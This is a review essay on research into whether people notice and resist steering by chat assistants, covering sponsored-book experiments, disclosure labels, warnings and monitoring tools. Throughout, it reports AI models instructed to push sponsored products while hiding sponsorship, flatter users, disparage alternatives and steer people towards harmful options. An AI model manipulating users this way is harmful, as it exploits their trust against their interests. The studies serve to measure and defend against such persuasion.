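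There is some sense in this, since a company may instruct an assistant to pose as a counsellor but is unlikely to have asked for false references. Still, someone has to decide that a system that invents references is good enough to release. Shi and colleagues argue that the organisations involved should be responsible, and at least one tribunal has agreed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for itself.

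The study put everyone who creates or deploys a model into one category, "company or developers", so it can't show whether participants distinguished the firm that trained the model from the operator that instructed it. Participants might correctly blame "the company" for a biased recommendation but have the wrong company in mind.

### Who gets the data and who pays

Some people leave the assistant's maker out of the picture altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to go through most of a hotel booking with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT. Gemini used Google Hotels, and ChatGPT used Expedia, a separate travel company. Participants then drew where their data went. Their drawings for Gemini fell into four types:

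- Key player (four people): Gemini does the main work and exchanges data with Google, but trust in Google doesn't extend to Gemini.
- Medium (four people): Gemini is a window through which people deal with Google.
- Representation (four people): Gemini and Google are the same thing.
- Agent (nine people): Gemini passes data straight to the hotel service, and Google as a company is absent.

All 21 participants drew the agent model for ChatGPT, in which data went from the user to ChatGPT and then to Expedia. OpenAI did not appear in the drawings. Sixteen participants had no privacy concerns about ChatGPT, whereas 20 had concerns about Gemini. Wang and colleagues think that the familiar Expedia logo made the outside company's role clear, while Google's services were hard to tell apart. The researchers consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

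The drawings can't fully explain the difference in concern. Of the nine people who drew the agent model for both systems, eight were concerned about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Google's reputation probably mattered too, and it may have mattered that ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish the booking themselves.

The interviews took place around the time Google renamed Bard to Gemini, well before ChatGPT carried ads. One participant already expected AI companies to use people's data for advertising eventually. ChatGPT now carries ads, so anyone who still pictures only a user, ChatGPT and Expedia leaves out the company that sells the ads and the businesses that buy them.

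People can expect a chat assistant to include advertising and still not know which parts of an answer are advertising. One participant interviewed by Shi and colleagues said that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model". The products in that study came with names and prices, which made the sales pitch easy to see. A single favourable sentence about a hotel would be harder to recognise as advertising.

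An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions. When it searches for a hotel, the hotel service also sends back text, which the model uses to decide what to recommend or do next. Some participants drew results coming back, but the interviews were about privacy, not whether those results might favour someone. A person could therefore know exactly who received their credit card number without ever considering who had arranged the list of hotels.

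### Six misconceptions and how models work now

Lin examines six popular beliefs about language models and argues that each takes something true too far.

| Belief | What is true | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text | Further training and tools greatly change what it can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | It learns from an enormous body of text | It learns many possible continuations, and bland replies usually reflect product choices |
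| It only copies its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages | Most replies recombine patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the model itself | The product may store information and reuse it |
| Safety training is a filter over a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Training changes the same internal values that hold the model's knowledge |
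| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human body or life | Neither conclusion follows from fluent text or from how training began |

The autocomplete theory is much less accurate than it used to be. Companies now also train models by trial and error on tasks such as coding, rewarding them for correct results, and connect them to search engines and other software. Lin gives an early example of a model that still predicted text but used some of that text to operate genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44.

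DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is a counterexample to the theory that a chat assistant has a neutral core beneath its filters. Filters in the official app interrupt replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but training also built some of the censorship into the model itself. Other groups have modified the model to answer such questions, but their versions aren't neutral either, because pretraining data has its own gaps and biases.

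Lin is less consistent about the last belief. Lin asserts that current models lack consciousness and unified beliefs, but concludes that the article's framework doesn't settle whether they understand or have agency. Assessing manipulation doesn't require an answer, since a reply can steer someone whether or not the system that produced it has a mind.

Beliefs about memory have more practical consequences. Lin separates three kinds of memory: what training has stored in the model, the text of the current conversation, and whatever the product saves elsewhere, such as a user profile. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are in debt. The model doesn't change as they type, but the product may save the detail and insert it into a later conversation, and the company may use the chat to train a future model. The person may instead think that the model has learned the detail permanently,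 or that closing the chat erases it.

People in the study by Shi and colleagues often objected when an assistant drew personal conclusions from earlier parts of a conversation. They knew about these conclusions because they could see them in the reply. If a lender's assistant used what it remembered about a borrower's debt to time an offer, but didn't mention the debt, the borrower would have no such clue. They would be even less likely to suspect it if they believed the assistant remembered nothing.

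### Two beliefs that lower people's guard

Believing that a chat assistant only predicts words, or that it is neutral, can make a person less watchful. Shi and colleagues found that some participants thought the model was trying to persuade them, others insisted it was merely predicting text, and a third group denied that it had feelings but described it as if it cared. The researchers suggest that people who see the model as merely predicting text may resist its influence but miss subtle cues. They didn't count how many people were in each group or test this hypothesis.

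A chat assistant can be used to influence people even if the model has no desires, just as an advertising jingle can serve the aims of the company that paid for it. Which words a model produces depends on what its developers rewarded and on any instructions an operator has added. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a word predictor may overlook this and reason, plausibly but wrongly, that nobody is trying to influence them because a word predictor has no desires.

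The belief in neutrality leads to the same conclusion in a different way. A participant in that study called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact". People who think like this may reason that a machine has no career or political party to protect, so its advice must be impartial. But an assistant can serve someone else's interests even if it has none of its own.

Both beliefs make it harder for people to use persuasion knowledge, which depends on recognising that someone has a motive. Treating the assistant as a person doesn't reliably solve this, because people who credit it with intentions may become warier if they see it as a salesperson, or more trusting if they see it as a friend.

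People can understand how a model was trained and still overlook the operator's instructions, which are part of the text the model receives in a conversation. Two travel sites can use the same model and get different recommendations because one has instructed it to favour a partner hotel. Customers couldn't tell which site had done this from what they know about training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would recommend a certain hotel to 20% of travellers without any special instruction, and to 70% if the site had told it to favour that hotel. A traveller who thinks there is a 30% chance of such an instruction, and then gets the recommendation, should raise that estimate to

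(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6,

or 60%. A traveller who is certain that the assistant is neutral starts at zero, and by the same formula stays at zero however often the hotel comes up. The first traveller now has a reason to put the same question to an assistant that the travel site doesn't run.

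## Whether people notice and resist steering by chat assistants

People check an assistant's recommendation elsewhere only if they suspect that somebody has influenced it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how many people suspect this. They built an online bookshop with hidden sponsors and, in one version, told customers about the sponsors in advance.

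### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.) Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to treat as sponsored, so someone who chose blindly would have a 20% chance of picking a sponsored one.

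One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to an assistant that ran on one of five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b. The assistant showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection accuracy |
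|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Placed them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading assistant | Instructed the model to push them and never mention sponsorship | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled assistant | Instructed the model to push them, but added a "Sponsored" label and a briefing beforehand | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
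| Concealing assistant | Instructed the model to push them without arousing suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral assistant did not clearly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the assistant to persuade raised that share by 34.4 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried out the instruction.

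The models praised sponsored books lavishly, linked them to what the customer had said they liked, and wrote on average 67 more words about them than about other books. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. Outright false claims were rare. Nearly every sponsored book was praised, so praise couldn't explain why customers chose sponsored books in some conversations but not others. Customers chose sponsored books more often when the model had been less enthusiastic about the other books. This is only an association, because the models chose their own tactics.

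The concealing assistant had instructions to keep its descriptions similar in length. It tailored its advice less and gave fewer warnings about rival books, which made it less persuasive and harder to detect. Compared with the neutral assistant, it still moved about 14% of customers to a sponsored book.

### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing a book, participants answered yes or no to a question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes then picked out the books that the assistant had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of these books that really had a sponsor. Everyone who answered no scored zero. A group's average is therefore roughly

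share who noticed bias × accuracy of those who noticed.

For the persuading assistant, the score is 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179. It is low mainly because most people said they had noticed nothing. Those who had noticed usually knew which books the assistant was promoting.

Even 22.3% may overstate how many people noticed bias. About 11% of people with the neutral assistant also reported bias, and only 37.6% of the books they picked out had a sponsor. If a similar share of people would report bias whatever the assistant wrote, only about one customer in nine noticed bias because of the persuasion itself.

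The labelled group's score may instead be too low. Every sponsored book carried a label, so anyone who read the labels could have named the promoted books, yet six in ten people said they had noticed no bias. Some must have missed the labels or forgotten them. Others may have noticed the labels but not thought of open advertising as bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. Asking which books somebody had paid to promote would have better tested whether people understood the labels.

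### Twice the recognition, almost the same choices

The label and briefing roughly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Adjusted for multiple comparisons, the plausible range for the true effect runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

Persuasion had added 34.4 points, so the label removed about 17% of its effect (5.7 / 34.4). The data are also compatible with a label that removed 44% of the effect and with one that removed none. It would be wrong to conclude that labels do nothing, but this one clearly left most of the influence in place. (The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the persuading group, as part of a separate study, so differences between the people in the two groups could hide or exaggerate a small effect.)

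One likely reason is that the label covered only part of the steering. It marked the sponsored book but not the lukewarm descriptions of the other four, which came from the same instruction. A customer who discounted the praise for the sponsored book might still have believed the others were dull. The models also wrote much the same descriptions as before and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

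### What people did after learning the truth

Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. In the group with the persuading assistant, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% in the search group, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant created real conviction, since people it had only pressured should have been quicker to take the money. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and more than six in ten people in every group took the dollar, so most participants can't have wanted their book very much.

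The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had sponsors and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance, by 3.2 points with the neutral assistant, and by about 5 points with each of the three persuading ones. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book recommended by the persuading assistant, 26 now gave it up, or about 17%. (Five others switched from the dollar to the book.)

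Most people therefore stood by their decision. But they could swap the book only for a dollar, so a reader who now preferred one of the other four novels had no way to show it.

The labelled group reacted as strongly as the others, although its members had known about the sponsorship. They may have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the label, such as how hard the assistant had pushed the sponsored books. They may also have felt foolish about keeping a book once the researchers said the study was about manipulation.

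### Naming the author and naming the motive

Many proposed labels would tell readers that an AI wrote a message but not what the message is for. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested a label of this kind in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, an experiment later published in *PNAS Nexus*. They used GPT-4o to write arguments for four policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed one argument to each of 1,601 Americans. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

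On average, readers' support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support rose about as much in this group as among readers who saw no label (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This estimate is much more precise than the one from the bookshop, and it means the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect.

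The label may have been flattering, since it credited an *expert* AI model. The arguments relied on evidence, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so readers had little reason to reject them because of who wrote them. Older readers were an exception, as they were less persuaded when they thought the author was an AI rather than a human. The study is from July 2024, and Gallegos and colleagues expect reactions to change as people get used to AI.

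Knowing that software wrote an argument doesn't tell a reader who wanted it written or what that person hoped to gain, since a charity and a casino can use the same model. People use persuasion knowledge when they recognise a motive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared disclosing that an argument comes from AI with disclosing the motive behind it. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to win support for the policy using facts and evidence, without revealing that goal.

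One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card before the conversation, and a banner throughout it, stating that they were talking to an AI. The third group's card added that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the order to keep the goal secret. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds.

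| What people learned | Average rise in support for the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The chatbot is an AI, and what it has instructions to do | 6.3 |

The AI label again made no meaningful difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that it gave people no new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The label therefore informed most readers in that study, and they were persuaded just as much. The author's identity seems not to matter much to people, even when they didn't already know it.

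Disclosing the motive cut the effect in half. People who saw the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't become noticeably angrier. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model. However, the researchers measured the reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that the reactions caused it.

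Disclosure looks much more effective here than in the bookshop experiment, where customers also knew that someone had a motive. The card contained far more than the word "Sponsored", and learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would make many people wary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card at once, so they can't say which part worked. A more honest company would have no secrecy order to disclose, so its disclosure might have less effect. The two experiments also measured different things. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may understate how far it succeeded, to avoid looking gullible, but a customer choosing a book has to pick something.

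It also isn't clear that everyone in the third group was better off. The chatbot argued from evidence, and some of its arguments were presumably good. The study can't show whether the disclosure helped people reject the weak ones or made them discount all the arguments equally.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, which is the less effective kind of disclosure. Separate EU rules require political ads to name their sponsor, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider these rules a better model for persuasive chatbots.

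### A label that describes the tactic

A label can also describe how an assistant behaves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. Some saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

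The warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. They had no clear effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may give people a false sense of protection.

The results support a more cautious conclusion, that the warnings did little to change either people's perceptions of the chatbot or its influence on them. The warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. The last two figures could be due to chance, but they aren't much smaller than the others. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat effects below 0.15 as negligible, and their data can't rule out an effect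 of about 0.2. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so there is no way to tell how much influence the warnings had to overcome.

### People who notice and are still moved

Group averages can't show whether the people who recognise steering are the ones who resist it. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, looked separately at the people who recognised it. Participants talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant that subtly promoted one of two products to some people and the other to the rest. They then made a hypothetical choice between the two.

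Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choices of about 36% of participants. For example, if 68 in 100 people chose a product when the assistant favoured it, only 32 would choose it when the assistant favoured its rival. Afterwards, 61% of participants said they had noticed an attempt to influence them. These people were steered less than the others, but the effect on them was still statistically significant.

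The sales pitch had a smaller effect on people who noticed it, but noticing may not have helped them at all. The researchers couldn't control who noticed, and people who already preferred the product the assistant wasn't promoting would be more likely both to notice the pitch and to turn it down. These people could account for the entire difference.

Far more people noticed the steering here than in the bookshop. When there are only two products, it is easier to notice an assistant repeatedly bringing up one of them. Werner and colleagues also asked a different question, whether the assistant had been trying to influence the choice, and people may find it easier to say yes to this than to accuse an assistant of bias.

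Few people bring up steering unless researchers ask about it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants rated four options in imaginary situations, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some situations were about money, such as buying a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. One option was the best and the other three were harmful. In the shopping situations, one harmful product probably didn't exist, one cost more than the budget, and one looked cheap but required a subscription.

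Two of the three assistants had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics. In the situations about money, the assistant with only a hidden goal led people to switch to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the neutral assistant. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list of tactics made no clear difference, so a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation to get similar results.

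Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In the situations about money, 13.2% of people with the simpler manipulative assistant wrote something about hidden motives, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% did so with either assistant. Sabour and colleagues infer from this that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because the researchers hadn't asked about motives, and people can suspect something without writing it down.

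### Suggestions inside a person's own writing

Steering is probably hardest to notice when the assistant doesn't seem to be giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. The suggestions affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards.

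*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports the same kind of effect in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about topics such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons while an assistant offered biased completions of their sentences. In a later survey, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on the earlier experiment, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" and says few people realise it is happening (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News).

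Most folk theories of persuasion involve somebody who wants something, such as a salesman or a sponsor. A person who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete tool has nobody like that to be wary of, and the finished argument appears under their own name. A label on the tool might tell them that an AI supplied the words, which they already know. To judge the suggestions, they would need to know which side the suggestions are biased towards.

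### Whether following a labelled recommendation is a mistake

Perhaps many customers in the labelled group read the label, considered the sponsored book anyway and decided that they liked it. That would be a reasonable choice, not a failure to resist. Software had picked the sponsored books at random from the same lists of popular titles as the others, so they were as good on average. Customers of the labelled assistant were also about as confident as search users that their book suited them. They had learned more about the sponsored book than about its rivals, which is a sensible reason to choose it.

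But the assistant had created that difference in knowledge. Because sponsorship was random, its enthusiasm gave customers no information about which book was better. About 27 in 100 people chose a sponsored book when the descriptions were neutral, compared with about 56 in 100 when the assistant pushed sponsored books that were labelled as such. At least 29 of those 56 would have chosen something else if the assistant had described all the books neutrally. They might have had good reasons for their choices, but the assistant had selected the reasons they heard.

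This hardly matters for a novel, but it matters more when the promoted option is worse, as in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, or more expensive. The online publication ProMarket describes an experiment in which 265 people each had 15 euros to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. People who took advice from chatbots tended to spend more than those who used ordinary search, without getting better products.

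In real markets, firms don't choose which products to sponsor at random either. A firm may pay to promote a product because it expects customers to like it or because the profit margin is high, and customers can't tell which from the label. People who trust the recommendation will do well in the first case and badly in the second.

Data like those from the bookshop could show whether a label helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. The assistant's search tool ranked the five books that best matched each request, then picked one of them at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was sometimes the closest match and sometimes the weakest of the five. If a label made people more discerning and not just more wary, it would have put them off the weak matches more than the close ones.

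## Whether warnings and lessons protect against AI persuasion

In the bookshop experiment, the assistant kept most of its influence on customers despite a briefing and a "Sponsored" label. Warnings have worked better in conversations about politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a few sentences about what language models can do cut the change in people's attitudes by roughly half.

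### A few sentences before a political argument

Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a language model for at least three exchanges, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to push people who started below 40 upwards and people who started above 60 downwards, and chose the direction at random for everyone in between. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

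Some participants first read a warning that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives beyond giving accurate information. They also read that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second study, another group read the same warning and also learned which answer this model would argue for.

The general warning reduced attitude change by 1.81 points in the housing study and by 3.23 points in the other study, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. Also telling people which way the model would argue brought the reduction to 3.50 points. This was not a detectable improvement, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. Perhaps people didn't need to be told, since they can see from a model's first reply that it is arguing against their opinion.

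### Half the effect, or two points

Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings removed 48.1% of the attitude change (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Their combined estimate in points was a reduction of 2.06. The two estimates seem inconsistent, because 2.06 is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people who saw no warning moved on average.

Both figures are correct, but they were averaged differently. The researchers calculated the share by dividing the warning's effect in each part of the experiments, such as a single subject, by how far unwarned people had moved there, and then averaging these percentages. They calculated the 2.06 by averaging the reductions in points without dividing first.

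An invented example shows how the results can come apart. Suppose that unwarned people move 4 points in a large experiment and 12 points in a small one, and that a warning halves the movement in both, removing 2 points and 6 points. If the large experiment gets nine times the weight because its estimate is more precise, the average reduction is

(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 6) = 2.4 points.

The average movement without a warning is 8 points, counting both experiments equally. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, although the warning removed 50% of the movement in each experiment.

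Something similar probably happened here. The housing study's estimate was about three times as precise as the other study's, and the combined figure of 2.06 is close to the housing study's 1.81. The share is the better guide if warnings remove a fairly constant fraction of any influence. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the fraction varied between subjects, though the estimate for any single subject was rough. The points are still useful because they show the size of the effect, and a warning that halves a small change in opinion prevents only a small change.

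The 8.42 points also include some movement that the model didn't cause. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the model always pushed people with extreme opinions towards the middle, so this drift looks like persuasion. It affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the comparison between them is still fair. But it inflates the total that the researchers used to calculate the share of persuasion the warning removed, so the true share may be more than half.

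The result agrees well with the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which showing people a chatbot's instructions also halved its effect. They estimated a reduction for each of their 60 policies. People who had read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't protect themselves by cutting the conversation short. The two teams worked in different countries with different models and found much the same thing, at least for political attitudes measured right after a conversation.

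### Playing the part of a model

These warnings were about motives. A lesson can instead teach people how a model works, in the hope of making them harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which the player plays a language model in training. The player predicts the next word of a text, then imitates example answers, and finally tries to pick which of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. Wrong choices raise the player's "loss", the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

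Fan and colleagues had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then met one of three persuaders: a chatbot collecting for the charity Save the Children, a chatbot that tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, or a booking assistant that prioritized certain "Featured" hotels in New York. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay anything or chose the hotel the assistant was promoting. Participants knew the money was imaginary.

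Playing the game multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. In the group that watched the video, 32.4% paid the chatbot that had no cause, which gives odds of 0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.48. Multiplying these odds by 0.58 gives 0.28, or about 22% of people paying. This is only an illustration, since 0.58 is an average over all three persuaders. The true benefit could be very small, because the upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect.

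Players also averaged 55.2 out of 70 on an AI literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for people who watched the video. But people with higher scores were not detectably harder to persuade, so the gain in measured literacy doesn't explain the result. Distrust doesn't explain it either, because trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own abilities, and the game may have taught them something that these ratings don't measure.

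A simpler possibility is that the game's entire effect came from teaching players about persuasion rather than about training. The game included examples of manipulative text, had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed them how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. Fan and colleagues could test this by removing the material on persuasion from one version of the game. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence that understanding how a model is trained protects anyone.

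### A dog that barks

An alert can arrive along with the manipulation, so people don't have to remember a lesson at the right moment. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and then prepare a presentation about social media with a chatbot's help. The scripts for ten of its 28 replies called for a dark pattern. The chatbot flattered people, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics nobody had raised, or encouraged people to ignore a risk.

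A separate language model checked each reply for these tactics. When it flagged a possible case, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the tactic and prompted the user to think again. One group could dismiss the alert, while another had to write an answer before continuing. Two other groups got no alerts but read a briefing about the tactics beforehand.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative replies they flagged |
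|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect on what people did, but briefings may still work. The briefing's apparent effect was 11.7 points, compared with 18 for the alert, and with 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers say the experiment could detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

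The choice of hotel is the clearest case of protection. The chatbot warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than another nearby. Half of the people without help chose the recommended hotel, compared with 13% of those who got alerts they could dismiss. At other points, following the chatbot wasn't obviously wrong. For example, it might compliment someone's taste and then make a suggestion that could have been good.

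Oddly, alerts changed people's choices without making them flag more manipulation. Flagging meant clicking an icon on the message, and people had little reason to report a message that the monitor had just warned them about. But people who got alerts also didn't report noticing more dark patterns when the researchers asked them afterwards. The alert may have made them pause long enough to compare the hotels. Or they may have switched from obeying the chatbot to obeying the monitor, which is why the researchers describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion and want independent auditors to check it.

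### Showing people the hidden plan

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave users far more detail. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

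After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative and took a short tour of an interface called DISARM. Tags beneath the replies then showed whether the chatbot was applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, an explanation of how the tactic might influence them, and the hidden incentive behind it.

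Without these disclosures, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. With them, beliefs moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but DISARM had information that real users lack. The chatbot recorded which tactic and incentive it would use before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to disclose it. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, the software's results hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

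Even when the manipulation was visible, people rarely confronted the chatbot about it. They showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages, disputed its advice in 28%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), but this may only be because people who found its advice convincing had less reason to argue.

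### Mechanism, motive and tactic

The experiments differ in what they taught people, when they taught it and how they measured the result.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can have instructions to persuade, and may be one-sided | Before | About half the attitude change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot's goal and instructions | Before and during | About half the attitude change |
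| Fan and colleagues | How training works, with examples of persuasion | Before | Odds of being persuaded 42% lower |
| *AI Watchdog* | Which tactic the chatbot may be using | During | 18 points less compliance |
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and the hidden incentive | During | 78% less belief change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with people who are wrong | During | No clear change in how right people felt |
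| Salvi and colleagues | The assistant promotes some products, and which ones | Before and during | 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices, possibly chance |

None of these experiments compared teaching people about mechanisms, motives and tactics while keeping everything else the same. Some of the results suggest that learning about motives helps, since the political warnings and DISARM all supplied a motive, whereas telling people that a chatbot tends to flatter did little. But customers in the bookshop knew that the assistant was promoting products and mostly followed it anyway, and the barking dog named tactics rather than motives and still changed what people did.

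The evidence on timing is slightly better. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden incentive. People who learned of it only then still rated the chatbot's advice more favourably than people who had seen the disclosures during the conversation. An impression may be easier to prevent than to undo. That would also fit what happened in the bookshop, where most people who had kept their book stood by it after learning the truth. However, DISARM users had also seen many more examples of the manipulation, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

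Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why their warnings about flattery failed. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings didn't reduce that feeling. People may also have believed that flattery works on others but not on them. Or the warnings may have made people think they understood the chatbot, a belief that earlier research has linked to relying more on AI advice. The experiment wasn't designed to test which explanation is right, though the unchanged feeling of being understood gives the first one some support.

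### Why political warnings worked better than a label on a book

The political warnings removed an estimated 48% of the attitude change, while the bookshop label removed an estimated 17% of the assistant's effect. Part of this gap could be chance. The data are compatible with a reduction as small as 37% for the warnings and as large as 44% for the label, so both true figures could be about 40%. But the best estimates differ enough that other explanations may be needed too.

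Someone who distrusts a chatbot's political argument, such as a case against the death penalty, can keep the opinion they already had, but a customer who distrusts a book recommendation still has to choose a book. Older research on forewarning likewise found that warnings work mainly when people care about the subject. Strong feelings don't seem to be essential, though, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the importance of their policy at only about 43 out of 100. Nobody has tested whether warnings work better when people already have an opinion. A researcher could do so by asking some customers to choose a book before they use the assistant.

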